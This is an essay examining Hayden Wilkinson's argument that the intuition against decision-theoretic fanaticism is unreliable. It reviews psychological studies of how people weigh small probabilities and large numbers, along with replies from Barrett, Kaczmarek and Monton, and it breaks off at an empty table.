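# Wilkinson's debunking of the intuition against fanaticism

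## Fanaticism and Wilkinson's argument against trusting intuition

In decision theory and ethics, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. The view concerns choices under risk, where an agent knows each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Decision theorists call such an option a lottery. The term "fanaticism" seems to go back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nicholas Beckstead, who wrote about tiny chances of enormous value in 2011 and 2013. Many people find the view absurd, and its few defenders have mostly accepted it because it follows from a larger theory they hold.

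Most of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2022) consists of arguments that people who reject fanaticism end up with worse problems than people who accept it. Wilkinson first spends about a page on the plainest objection, that fanaticism is too absurd to be true. He answers that people reason badly about small probabilities, so their sense of absurdity should count for little. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief deserves little weight because its source is unreliable. Even if such an argument succeeds, the belief may still be true.

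### The two lotteries and Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson defines fanaticism with two lotteries:

- **Safe:** value *v* with probability 1.
- **Risky:** value *V* with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* large enough that a lottery with probability ε of yielding *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. The order matters because the fanatic names the prize only after a critic has named the sure good and the tiny probability, so the prize may be absurdly large, as long as it is finite.

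To reject fanaticism, a person needs only one pair of ε and *v* for which no prize is enough. An anti-fanatic can therefore back a one-in-a-thousand or even a one-in-a-million chance of saving many lives, and still hold that at some point further increases in the prize stop helping. The judgement behind this position, called the anti-fanatical intuition, is that it is wrong to give up a sure good for a minuscule chance of a vast one, however vast.

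Because *V* is finite, the definition doesn't depend on whether infinite value is possible. The value 0 need not represent an empty or worthless world. The zero on Wilkinson's scale is set by convention, as it is in Celsius, so an outcome at 0 may contain a great many happy lives. Only the ratios between differences in value are meaningful. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states a version that also covers harms, on which every bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of extreme disaster.

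Wilkinson's main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one more death with the money. (Wilkinson admits that the certainty is a simplification, and cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell of $3,710 per child's death prevented.) The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers might run blissful minds forever. There is a tiny chance that this donation makes the difference between success and failure, and so brings infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

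The chance could be 1 in 10^100, so a donor who takes the gamble will almost certainly let someone die for nothing. The prize in the story is infinite, while the definition of fanaticism uses only finite prizes, but Wilkinson connects the two with a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If saving a large enough finite number of lives with probability ε is better than saving one life for certain, then saving infinitely many lives with the same probability must be better too. So anyone who turns down the gamble in Dyson's Wager, whatever its odds, has to reject fanaticism.

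### Why expected value theory favours the gamble

Expected value theory is the view that one lottery is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted sum of value is greater. Suppose that each life saved has a value of 1. Saving one life for certain has an expected value of 1, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected value of 2. The second option is therefore better, even though it will fail 999 times in 1,000. In general, a probability ε of value *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than a certain value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε. This threshold is finite for any ε above zero. For example, a 1 in 10^100 chance of saving more than 10^100 lives is better than saving one life for certain.

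The calculation's second assumption is that value has no upper limit. Wilkinson mostly works with totalism, which holds that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, so additional good lives always add value at the same rate. He notes that many rival theories also let value grow without limit and run into similar cases.

A person who ranks lotteries by expected utility can reach a different verdict, because utility is an increasing function of value that may flatten out. For example, the utility of saving *n* lives could be 1,000*n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000). The first life then adds almost exactly 1, each later life adds less than the one before, and the total stays below 1,000 however many lives are saved.

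| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1-in-100 chance of 2,000 lives | 20 | 6.67 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 lives | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000,000 lives | 100 | 0.10 |

All three gambles beat the sure rescue by expected lives saved, but only the first does with the bounded function. In the last row, the expected utility would stay below 0.1 however many lives replaced the million, since the prize can contribute at most a ten-thousandth of 1,000. With this function, then, no prize is large enough at those odds to beat the sure rescue, and fanaticism is false. Wilkinson grants that bounded utility can avoid the fanatical verdict but objects to it on other grounds. Bradley Monton proposes discounting small probabilities instead, which means treating those below some threshold as zero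 when making decisions.

A person can reject fanaticism by adopting a well-defined rule. Many people want such a rule because the fanatical verdict seems wrong to them, so it matters how much weight that intuition deserves.

### Wilkinson's reply to the argument from intuition

Wilkinson suspects that the most persuasive objection to fanaticism is that it is "just so frightfully counterintuitive that it must be false". He shares the intuition. Of the donor who gives up saving a life for a chance of 1 in 10^100, he writes, "Surely not, says my own intuition."

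Both camps agree that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but they disagree about what that intuition is evidence of. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, grants that anti-fanaticism has "great intuitive appeal" but argues that the intuitions are untenable. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and defends the rival view, which he calls moderation, as common sense.

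Wilkinson answers in two paragraphs of psychology and a short conclusion. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. People's initial intuitions about probability are often wrong.
2. Their intuitions about what to do when an outcome is unlikely are no better.
3. In many contexts, many people treat unlikely events as if they had probability zero, even when the true probability is as high as 1 per cent.
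4. On reflection, treating a 1 per cent chance as zero is clearly foolish.
5. The anti-fanatical intuition is an intuition about what to do when an outcome is unlikely.
6. So the anti-fanatical intuition deserves little weight.

Wilkinson supports the first premise with well-known errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. He supports the second and third with studies of jurors weighing fingerprint evidence, people judging a risky operation, and people deciding whether to buy insurance. The fifth premise appears only in a single clause, where he counts the intuition against fanatical verdicts among those that have been discredited.

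The argument depends heavily on that clause. The class of low-probability cases stretches from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10^100, a range of 98 orders of magnitude, and the foolishness in premise 4 is obvious because 1 per cent, as Wilkinson remarks, is not so low. Someone could agree that it is foolish to ignore a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm and still think it sensible to ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson says only that "with a little more scrutiny, those intuitions may appear foolish too", which is a cautious inference from the bad record of such intuitions.

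Premise 4 is also a judgement about how to treat a small probability. If no such judgement deserved any trust, premise 4 would be as untrustworthy as the intuition it is meant to help discredit. Wilkinson avoids this problem by distinguishing initial intuitions from what people think on reflection, and applying the psychological evidence only to the initial intuitions. The argument is therefore stronger against an immediate reaction to Dyson's Wager than against the view of someone who has done the arithmetic, understood that ε is above zero, and still thinks the donor should buy the bednets.

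### A general and a specific reading

The argument can mean two rather different things, depending on what connects the psychological errors to the recoil from fanaticism.

On the general reading, human judgement is unreliable wherever small probabilities are involved, whichever way it errs. Wilkinson's conclusion supports this reading, since it covers intuitions about low-probability cases as a group. So does his choice of examples, because some of the errors he lists go in opposite directions. Availability bias leads people to overestimate the chance of things that come easily to mind, while unfounded optimism leads them to underestimate other chances. A debunker who argues this way does not have to explain where the anti-fanatical intuition comes from, only show that intuitions of its kind often go wrong. But the argument would also weaken any intuition about small probabilities that supported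 fanaticism.

On the specific reading, people recoil from fanaticism because they treat the small probability as zero. If ε is zero, the risky lottery is worth nothing however large *V* is, so any sure good beats it. This closely fits the intuition that no increase in the prize would make the lottery better than the sure good. A mistake about probability alone can produce this intuition only if it reduces the probability to zero. Someone who treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a billion will hold out for a prize a thousand times larger, but some finite prize will still win them over, at least if there is no upper limit on how much they can value a prize.

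Wilkinson never states the causal claim outright, but his text suggests it. Right before the conclusion, he observes that many people treat low probabilities as zero, which is the only error he describes that would produce the anti-fanatical verdict by itself.

Suppose that people turn out to overreact to small chances at least as often as they ignore them. This would support the general reading, as further evidence that people judge small chances poorly. But it would count against the specific reading, because a person who overestimates ε should find the gamble more attractive than it really is. An intuition against the gamble would then have persisted despite a bias towards accepting it.

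### From the working paper to the published text

Wilkinson used the same fallacies and studies in an earlier working paper, *In defence of fanaticism* (2020, revised January 2021), but stated the intuition more fully there. He wrote that something so improbable "can never tip the scales" against a certain good, a sentence missing from the published text. This nearly describes someone who gives the event no weight at all, and it fits the specific reading better than anything in the published section.

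In the working paper, he also wrote that the idea that one may ignore outcomes with a probability of 1 per cent fails under scrutiny "and so is likely mistaken", but he cut the quoted words from the published paper. This small cut keeps the argument focused more on how much weight an intuition carries and less on whether it is false.

In the working paper, Wilkinson ends the discussion by stating its purpose, which is to show that the appeal to intuition is "dubious enough" that the arguments for fanaticism deserve a look. In the published version, he adds replies to two more objections, one from Nicholas Smith and one from Monton, and moves the statement of purpose to the start and end of the longer section. He opens by writing that even readers who like the objections better than he does should find that "the arguments in favor are still worth hearing", and closes by calling the case against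 fanaticism "wobbly enough to seriously consider whether Fanaticism might be true".

Wilkinson uses the evidence that people are bad at probability only to keep readers from rejecting fanaticism as soon as they see it defined, and the evidence should be judged by that modest aim. He does not infer from it that fanaticism is true. Still, the weight of the intuition matters later, because his positive arguments are comparative. They claim that rejecting fanaticism leads to consequences he finds more absurd than fanaticism itself. A reader who still gives the intuition a good deal of weight can consider all of those arguments and reject fanaticism anyway. Barrett does, concluding that there is little reason to doubt the common-sense commitment to moderation.

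### Adding scope insensitivity

These mistakes all concern ε, but people may be no better at grasping *V*, the other number in the risky lottery. In the published paper, Wilkinson does not mention scope insensitivity, which is the failure to value a good more, or much more, when there is far more of it. He also does not use the term "probability neglect", which means a failure to respond to how likely an outcome is and can lead people to either ignore a small risk or overreact to it. He does describe something close to it when he says that many people choose with no regard for the chances of loss or gain. But his nearest phrase, "neglecting small probabilities", occurs in his reply to Smith, where it refers to a policy that someone might try to justify, not to a bias.

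*Why I'm a fanatic*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds to Wilkinson's argument. It quotes his passage on low probabilities, then blames the resistance to fanaticism on two biases: rounding small risks down to zero and scope insensitivity. It argues that people register all very large numbers simply as "very large". For example, they will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If a billion lives do not feel much better than a million, it is unsurprising that a small chance of a billion has little appeal.

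This would strengthen Wilkinson's case more than adding a second bias usually does, because it produces the anti-fanatical intuition by a separate mechanism. The bounded function in the table can also describe how good a rescue feels. A person whose feelings level off in this way will choose to save one life for certain over a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving any number of lives, even if they understand exactly what 1 in 10,000 means. The specific reading would then no longer depend on people treating ε as exactly zero. It could hold even if people often take small probabilities seriously, so long as their feelings about the number of lives saved level off early enough.

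The debunker attributes the flattening in the table to a failure to feel the size of the prize, but the utility function that some anti-fanatics deliberately recommend has the same shape. To call the flattening an error, the debunker needs a reason that doesn't already assume that value has no upper limit. The bird example provides one for ordinary numbers, since hardly anyone would say on reflection that 198,000 more birds are worth next to nothing. There is no such check for the quantities that fanaticism involves, which are 10^100 lives and upwards. Whether concern should keep growing at that scale is what fanatics and defenders of bounded utility disagree about.

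## What the psychology of small probabilities shows

Wilkinson describes each of his three experiments, on fingerprint evidence, surgery and insurance, in a single sentence. The fingerprint and insurance results are more mixed than those sentences suggest. A large literature also describes people giving too much weight to small chances.

### The three experiments

Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, described a hypothetical robbery to a nationally representative sample of adults eligible for jury service. Some participants read an examiner's flat conclusion about whether the defendant's prints matched those at the scene, while others read an estimate of the probability of a match. Participants then rated how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints and committed the crime. Strong probabilistic evidence produced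 about the same ratings as a flat statement of a match. Weaker probabilistic evidence lowered the ratings, but participants otherwise did not distinguish between different match probabilities.

Wilkinson writes that jurors are "just as likely to convict" whether the chance of a false positive is 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. But Garrett and colleagues summarise their findings as ratings of likelihood, not convictions, and Wilkinson doesn't mention that the ratings dropped for weaker evidence. It is also unclear why people were otherwise insensitive to the differences, since someone would give the same rating for 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 whether they treated both as zero or both as 1 in 20. In a later mock-jury experiment, described by the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, participants voted on guilt and relied less on fingerprints once they had learned about error rates. So people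 can take a chance of error into account when someone points it out.

Wilkinson's surgery example comes from Gurmankin and Baron (2005), who asked doctors and laypeople to rate how bad various medical risks were. By Wilkinson's account, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. That equal treatment makes this the closest of the three results to what he needs. But ratings are poorly suited to detecting how people respond to a 1 per cent risk. If a certain harm rates 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, a 1 per cent chance of it should rate about 0.5, and a respondent who answers in whole numbers could reasonably write 0.

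McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a loss of $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where the expected loss is 4 cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. A second experiment kept the probability at 1 per cent and raised the loss to $40. The same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds.

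Wilkinson reports that subjects "were unwilling to pay any money at all" to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. But this was true only of the first group of bidders, and the loss was $40, which is not catastrophic. McClelland and colleagues conclude that people either dismiss unlikely hazards or worry about them too much, and say this agrees with evidence from outside the laboratory.

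The split also appears when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities of loss. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and multiplying the vague probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people offered. Participants' worry mattered much more than their estimates of how likely the loss was.

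Older research supports the idea that some people ignore risks altogether. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), laboratory subjects bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of the paper's two explanations is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. But in some later experiments with real losses, subjects bought more insurance against the rarer event.

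Some people do treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, as Wilkinson says. But in the insurance study he cites, others facing the same chance gave it too much weight.

### Overweighting small chances

The standard description of how people weigh probabilities comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions, the students chose between lotteries and sure sums of money, from which the experimenters worked out what each lottery was worth to each student. The median student valued a 1 per cent chance of winning $200 at $10, five times its expected value of $2. When the chance of a gain was 10 per cent or less, the students favoured the risky option in 78 per cent of their choices.

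Tversky and Kahneman fitted the choices about gains with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability, *w(p)* is the weight it gets in the decision, and γ controls how much the two differ. If γ is 1, people weight probabilities correctly. The median estimate was 0.61. For a 1 per cent chance, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.9939. Raising their sum, 1.0542, to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.0903. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives 0.055, so a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent.

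| Stated probability | Weight when γ = 0.61 | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 4,600 | about 220 |
| 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 10^11 | about 10 million |

The last two rows are pure extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only between 5 and 95 per cent, and they expect people to seek risk over small chances of gain only when the outcomes are not extreme. Still, the formula gives an idea of how overweighting would affect a fanatical choice. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the subjective value of a gain grows as the gain to the power 0.88. Someone who valued gains this way and weighted probabilities by the formula would give up one life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of saving about 2 × 10^69 lives. This person would therefore be a fanatic, and would accept a much smaller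 potential gain than the more than 10^100 lives required under expected value theory.

Strong feelings can make the overweighting worse. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

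| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

To avoid the penalty, the 1 per cent group offered five times the expected loss of 20 cents. To avoid the shock, the 99 per cent group offered less than 50 per cent more than the 1 per cent group, although their chance of a shock was 99 times as high. If $10 is the right price for avoiding a 99 per cent chance of a shock, the right price for a 1 per cent chance is about 10 cents, and the median offer was 70 times that. These shocks were imaginary, and the effect may be weaker with real ones. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries over real shocks, and the estimated probability weighting function was similar to those from earlier studies of losing money. Participants therefore still overweighted small chances, but only about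 as much as people do with monetary losses.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, based an account of public fear on results like these. He uses the term mainly for overreaction, in which people concentrate on a frightening outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a test in which law students said what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, the median was $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. When it was described gruesomely, the medians were $100 and $200, so students were willing to pay more to remove the smaller risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser treat that reversal as noise, and the groups were small (those with reported sizes had 13 to 19 students). But paying $200 to remove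 a one-in-a-million risk implies a value of $200 million per death avoided, so it is hard to say that these students ignored the small probability.

Most of this evidence concerns harms, while the gamble in Dyson's Wager offers a benefit. Sunstein argues that hope works the same way, citing people who buy lottery tickets at odds of 1 in 76 million while picturing the prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred an emotionally flat prize to an exciting one when both were certain, but preferred the exciting one when both were unlikely. Such a bias should attract people to long shots with wonderful prizes. The positronium minds might be an exception, since few people can picture them, and a child dying of malaria is much easier to imagine.

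### Preference or confusion

Economists disagree about whether overweighting is an error. Some people may like long shots, in which case the weighting function describes a taste. Others may be unsure how to value a lottery and give an answer somewhere in the middle, which leads them to overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked participants how sure they were of their own valuations and found that the valuations of less certain participants varied less with the probability.

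Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, went further by comparing lotteries with riskless versions of them. Participants valued sets of boxes containing money. In one version they would receive the contents of a box drawn at random, and in the other the average of all the boxes, which involved no risk. The valuations followed much the same pattern in both versions, which suggested that apparent attitudes to risk mostly reflect difficulty with the calculation. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and traced the similarity to participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Participants who had understood the instructions mostly valued the riskless boxes correctly, but their valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual distortions.

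The confusion account is more useful to Wilkinson because it makes ordinary judgements about small chances look like guesswork. If people overweight small chances as a matter of taste, he needs another reason to call that a mistake. On both accounts, though, this typical overweighting makes an unlikely prize more tempting.

### Scope insensitivity and the size of the prize

People's responses to very large numbers could have the opposite effect. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), separate groups said what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) offers one explanation. More of a good keeps adding value when people judge its value by calculation, but the amount makes relatively little difference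 when they judge by feeling.

Judging by the bird survey, the size of *V* would matter very little. The largest group of birds was a hundred times the size of the smallest, but it raised the payment by only a tenth. Suppose the appeal of a rescue always grew at that rate. For a 1 per cent chance, even overweighted to 5.5 per cent, to match the sure good, the prize would have to be about 18 times as appealing. That would take about thirty hundredfold increases, or some 10^61 times as many birds. The calculation is crude, but it shows that scope insensitivity could easily overwhelm the overweighting of small chances and make people strongly dislike the gamble.

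This makes scope insensitivity a better explanation of the anti-fanatical intuition than any of the errors Wilkinson lists. But the experimental support for applying it here is weak. How much people will pay to save birds depends on their income as well as on how much they care about birds, and each group in the survey saw only one number. A donor considering Dyson's Wager, by contrast, compares lives with lives and sees both numbers.

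Sunstein notes that people evaluate small risks better when they see them side by side, but reports that the improvement is limited. In one study he describes, people who saw both options would pay only 20 per cent more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If people handle large numbers of lives about as badly as small risks, they would still be quite insensitive to scope when comparing options side by side.

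### The direction of the error

If people recoil from fanaticism because they treat ε as zero, then those who bid nothing at 1 per cent in the insurance experiments should refuse the gamble in Dyson's Wager, and those who bid far too much should find it attractive. None of the experiments described here offered participants such a gamble, so the link between the laboratory error and the philosophical intuition remains a conjecture. The conjecture is also slightly awkward for Wilkinson, because the insurance bids split into two camps while most people seem to find fanaticism absurd.

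He could reply that more people treat a chance as zero as it gets smaller. Sunstein reports some evidence for this. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90 per cent said that they would not wear a seat belt. But Sunstein also describes an insurance study in which the average premium people would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. If more people had treated the risk as zero as it fell, the average premium should have fallen too.

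The debunker can reply more simply by relying on the general reading of the argument, where the direction of the error does not matter. People who ignore a small chance in one setting and pay 70 times too much to avoid it in another are unreliable judges of small chances. The wording of a risk can also change how it feels. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* found that people judged a risk of "1 in 200" to be bigger and more alarming than the same risk written as "5 in 1000".

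This reply is good but limited. Most of the errors in these experiments are errors of degree, in which people give a chance five or seventy times the weight it should have, and these change only how large a prize people require. Of the errors described here, only treating the chance as zero and scope insensitivity come close to explaining why people would refuse however large the prize is.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10^18

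The smallest probability in any of these experiments is 1 in 10 million, and many people who would take a gamble at those odds would refuse it only at something like 1 in 10^18 or 1 in 10^100. Psychologists have not established how the weighting function behaves between those probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them, and *Rediscovering Risk*, an overview for consumer researchers, warns that near zero "all bets are off". At 1 in 10^100, a person with a threshold gives the chance no weight, while the 1992 formula gives it about 10^39 times too much.

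A larger difficulty is that ignoring the chance becomes less obviously a mistake. With seat belts, repetition makes the mistake plain. Someone who takes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 of them, and at 1 in 4 million per trip the lifetime risk of death is 1 per cent. For this reason, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest showing people the chance of loss over a longer period, so that they take rare disasters seriously. Large populations have a similar effect. Sunstein says that an individual can sensibly treat a very low risk as zero, but that a regulator should care about a risk of 1 in 500,000 if 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them will be harmed.

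Neither correction helps when the probability is 1 in 10^100. If every atom in the observable universe were a donor who took the gamble once, with independent chances of success, almost certainly none would succeed. So the reasoning that exposes the everyday error does not apply to the cases that divide fanatics from anti-fanatics. Ignoring such a chance may still be wrong, but a fanatic needs another argument to show that.

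A participant's quick answer about insurance is also very different from a philosopher's considered view of Dyson's Wager. Experience alone may not make quick answers more like considered ones, since the two groups of bidders in McClelland and colleagues' experiment still bid differently after 50 rounds. Better presentation helps more. The difference in people's responses to "1 in 200" and "5 in 1000" disappeared when they saw the risk as a grid of icons, and Sunstein describes attempts to reduce probability neglect with visual aids and comparisons to familiar risks.

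A philosopher who has worked through the numbers has some of these advantages, so their judgement is unlikely to come from misreading the odds. Barrett relies on such considered judgements to defend moderation. Scope insensitivity may be harder for a philosopher to avoid. Nobody can draw a grid with 10^100 icons, and a person can write that number correctly and still feel no different when it changes to 10^200.

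## Replies from those who reject fanaticism

Barrett concedes Wilkinson's point about quick judgements but denies that it settles much. He argues that his own opposition to fanaticism is a considered view that has grown stronger with reflection. He gives two reasons, one about a coin and one about infinite value.

### The St. Petersburg coin

Suppose a donor can either give to a malaria charity or pay to create a coin that someone will flip until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip *n*, 2^*n* happy lives come into existence, so there is a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4 lives, a 1/8 chance of 8 lives, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected number of lives. Since there are infinitely many results, the total has no limit, and under expected value theory creating the coin is better than saving any finite number of lives. Barrett objects that this value seems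 far too high and that it makes the coin better than every outcome the coin could produce, because the flips will always end in some finite number of lives.

Fanatics who reject expected value theory face the same problem with a slightly different coin-flip gamble. By fanaticism, for every *n* there is a prize so large that a 1/2^*n* chance of it is better than *n* lives for certain. The new gamble pays the *n*th of these prizes if the first heads comes on flip *n*. By Stochastic Dominance, it is better than a 1/2^*n* chance of the *n*th prize alone. It is therefore better than *n* lives for certain, however large *n* is, and so better than anything it can pay out.

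Barrett's first complaint mostly repeats the original intuition. A coin that yields nothing unless it lands heads within 1,000 flips has an expected value of 1,000 lives, but the last of those lives comes from a chance of about 1 in 10^301. Someone who thinks that 1,000 lives is too much to give up for the coin gives almost no weight to such chances, which is the judgement Wilkinson wants to discredit. Monton suggests ignoring chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would make the original coin worth about 50 lives (Barrett's figure is 46).

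The debunking argument doesn't answer the second complaint, which doesn't depend on how much weight any particular small chance deserves. Suppose a fanatic has flipped the coin and won a trillion lives. A fresh coin is better than a trillion lives, so the fanatic should give up the winnings for another flip, and this would be true whatever the result had been. In Barrett's version, a person holds one unflipped coin and pays a little to exchange it for a slightly better one. After seeing what the better coin yields, the person will pay any finite sum to get the first coin back, though they could have kept it for nothing. Someone with a perfect grasp of small probabilities would make the same trades.

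A fanatic can answer that the coin gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas the definition of fanaticism concerns gambles with only two. Petra Kosonen says in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that it is debatable whether we can learn anything about finite cases from such infinite ones. This answer has some force, since the gamble is not better than its best outcome if the coin must stop after a fixed number of flips. But the construction above starts with two-outcome gambles and adds only Stochastic Dominance, which Wilkinson finds "overwhelmingly plausible". A fanatic must therefore either restrict that principle or accept that a lottery can be better than every outcome it might yield.

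### Chances of infinite value

Barrett's second reason is that a fanatic who wants to do good should always be looking for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely. Given the same modest assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any certain finite good, and nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. Some people reply to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, and that the chances of pleasing one and angering another cancel out. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they cancelled exactly in every case.

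This objection adds less than the coin example does. Wilkinson already accepts a tiny chance of an infinite prize in Dyson's Wager, and Barrett extends that verdict from one strange donation to everything a donor does. The result is harder to accept, but the objection still relies on the judgement that tiny chances of vast value are not worth pursuing. A reader who has come to distrust that judgement about the single donation has little reason to trust it here.

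### What the considered intuition responds to

Barrett also uses intuitions to choose between anti-fanatical theories, which suggests what his considered judgements respond to. In one of his cases, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90 per cent chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research seems better, but a theory with bounded utility can favour the sure rescue if the value of saving 1,000 lives is already close enough to the upper bound. Barrett infers that bounded utility doesn't capture what bothers people about fanaticism, since it can count against enormous prizes even when they are likely.

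This doesn't show that the intuition is free of scope insensitivity, because a person who is badly insensitive to scope would share Barrett's reaction to both gambles. If the appeal of a rescue grows as slowly as the payments in the bird survey, by a tenth for each hundredfold increase in the number saved, then saving 10^27 lives is about three times as appealing as saving 1,000. That is enough to make the research attractive at a probability of 90 per cent, but nowhere near enough at 1 in 10^18.

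In another case, the research has only a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 lives, but there is a 1 per cent chance that this many lives will exist whatever the donor does. A rule that ignores only tiny chances of reaching a very high total now favours the research, because the chance of such a total is above 1 per cent. Barrett still prefers the charity that would save 1,000 lives, so he is drawn to a rule that ignores tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. The debunker can explain this too, since someone who rounds 1 in 10^18 down to zero will see no difference between a 1 per cent chance and one that is 1 in 10^18 higher. Reflection has made Barrett's intuitions more systematic, but they still match what the alleged errors would produce.

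Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suspects that the intuition against fanaticism has a different source. He imagines a shifty man who asks for his pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. He also imagines a warlord who, for the same change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, even if the two offers had equal expected value. His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, while magic would overturn his whole understanding of the world.

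If Kaczmarek is right that the intuition responds to outlandishness, Wilkinson's evidence about small probabilities does not undermine it. This would not help anti-fanatics much, because a person could ignore outlandish possibilities and be a fanatic about everything else. The two cases also differ in probability. If the warlord's medicine would save a million children, the offers can have equal expected value only if the magic is a billion times less likely than the snow. Kaczmarek may therefore still be reacting to probability.

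### Monton and the single life

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* appeared in 2019, so it is one of Wilkinson's targets rather than a reply to him. It offers a reason to refuse long shots that doesn't start from intuitions about particular cases. People often defend expected value theory as a good long-run policy. If someone takes the same gamble enough times, with independent results, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for long shots to average out.

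Suppose someone takes 10,000 gambles in a lifetime, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99 per cent, so the chance of winning at least once is about 1 per cent. They would need about 693,000 gambles for an even chance of winning at least once. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post with a similar argument, considers a person who accepts one deal every second for 60 years, each with a 1 in 10^21 chance of success. The chance that at least one of these 1.9 billion deals succeeds is about 2 in a trillion.

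*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends Monton's approach, reports that he wants people to evaluate repeated decisions collectively. This also helps him avoid the everyday error about seat belts, because a small risk that adds up over a lifetime of driving still counts. But a chance of 1 in 10^18 stays negligible even after a lifetime of repetition.

However, Monton's argument works better against the long-run defence of gambling than as a case for refusing the gambles. Someone who takes 10,000 one-in-a-million gambles has about a 1 per cent chance of winning an enormous prize, and Wilkinson's complaint was that people should not ignore chances of 1 per cent. Monton can conclude that the gambler has chosen badly only if he also judges that so small a chance cannot make up for an almost certain loss. That judgement is close to the anti-fanatical intuition, applied to a whole life instead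 of a single gamble.

Wilkinson's own answer is different. He grants that Monton's argument has some appeal when people are choosing for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless agents, and if they all take fanatical gambles, he says, some of the gambles will eventually pay off. This depends heavily on the numbers:

| Independent attempts | Chance of success each time | Chance of at least one success |
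|---|---|---|
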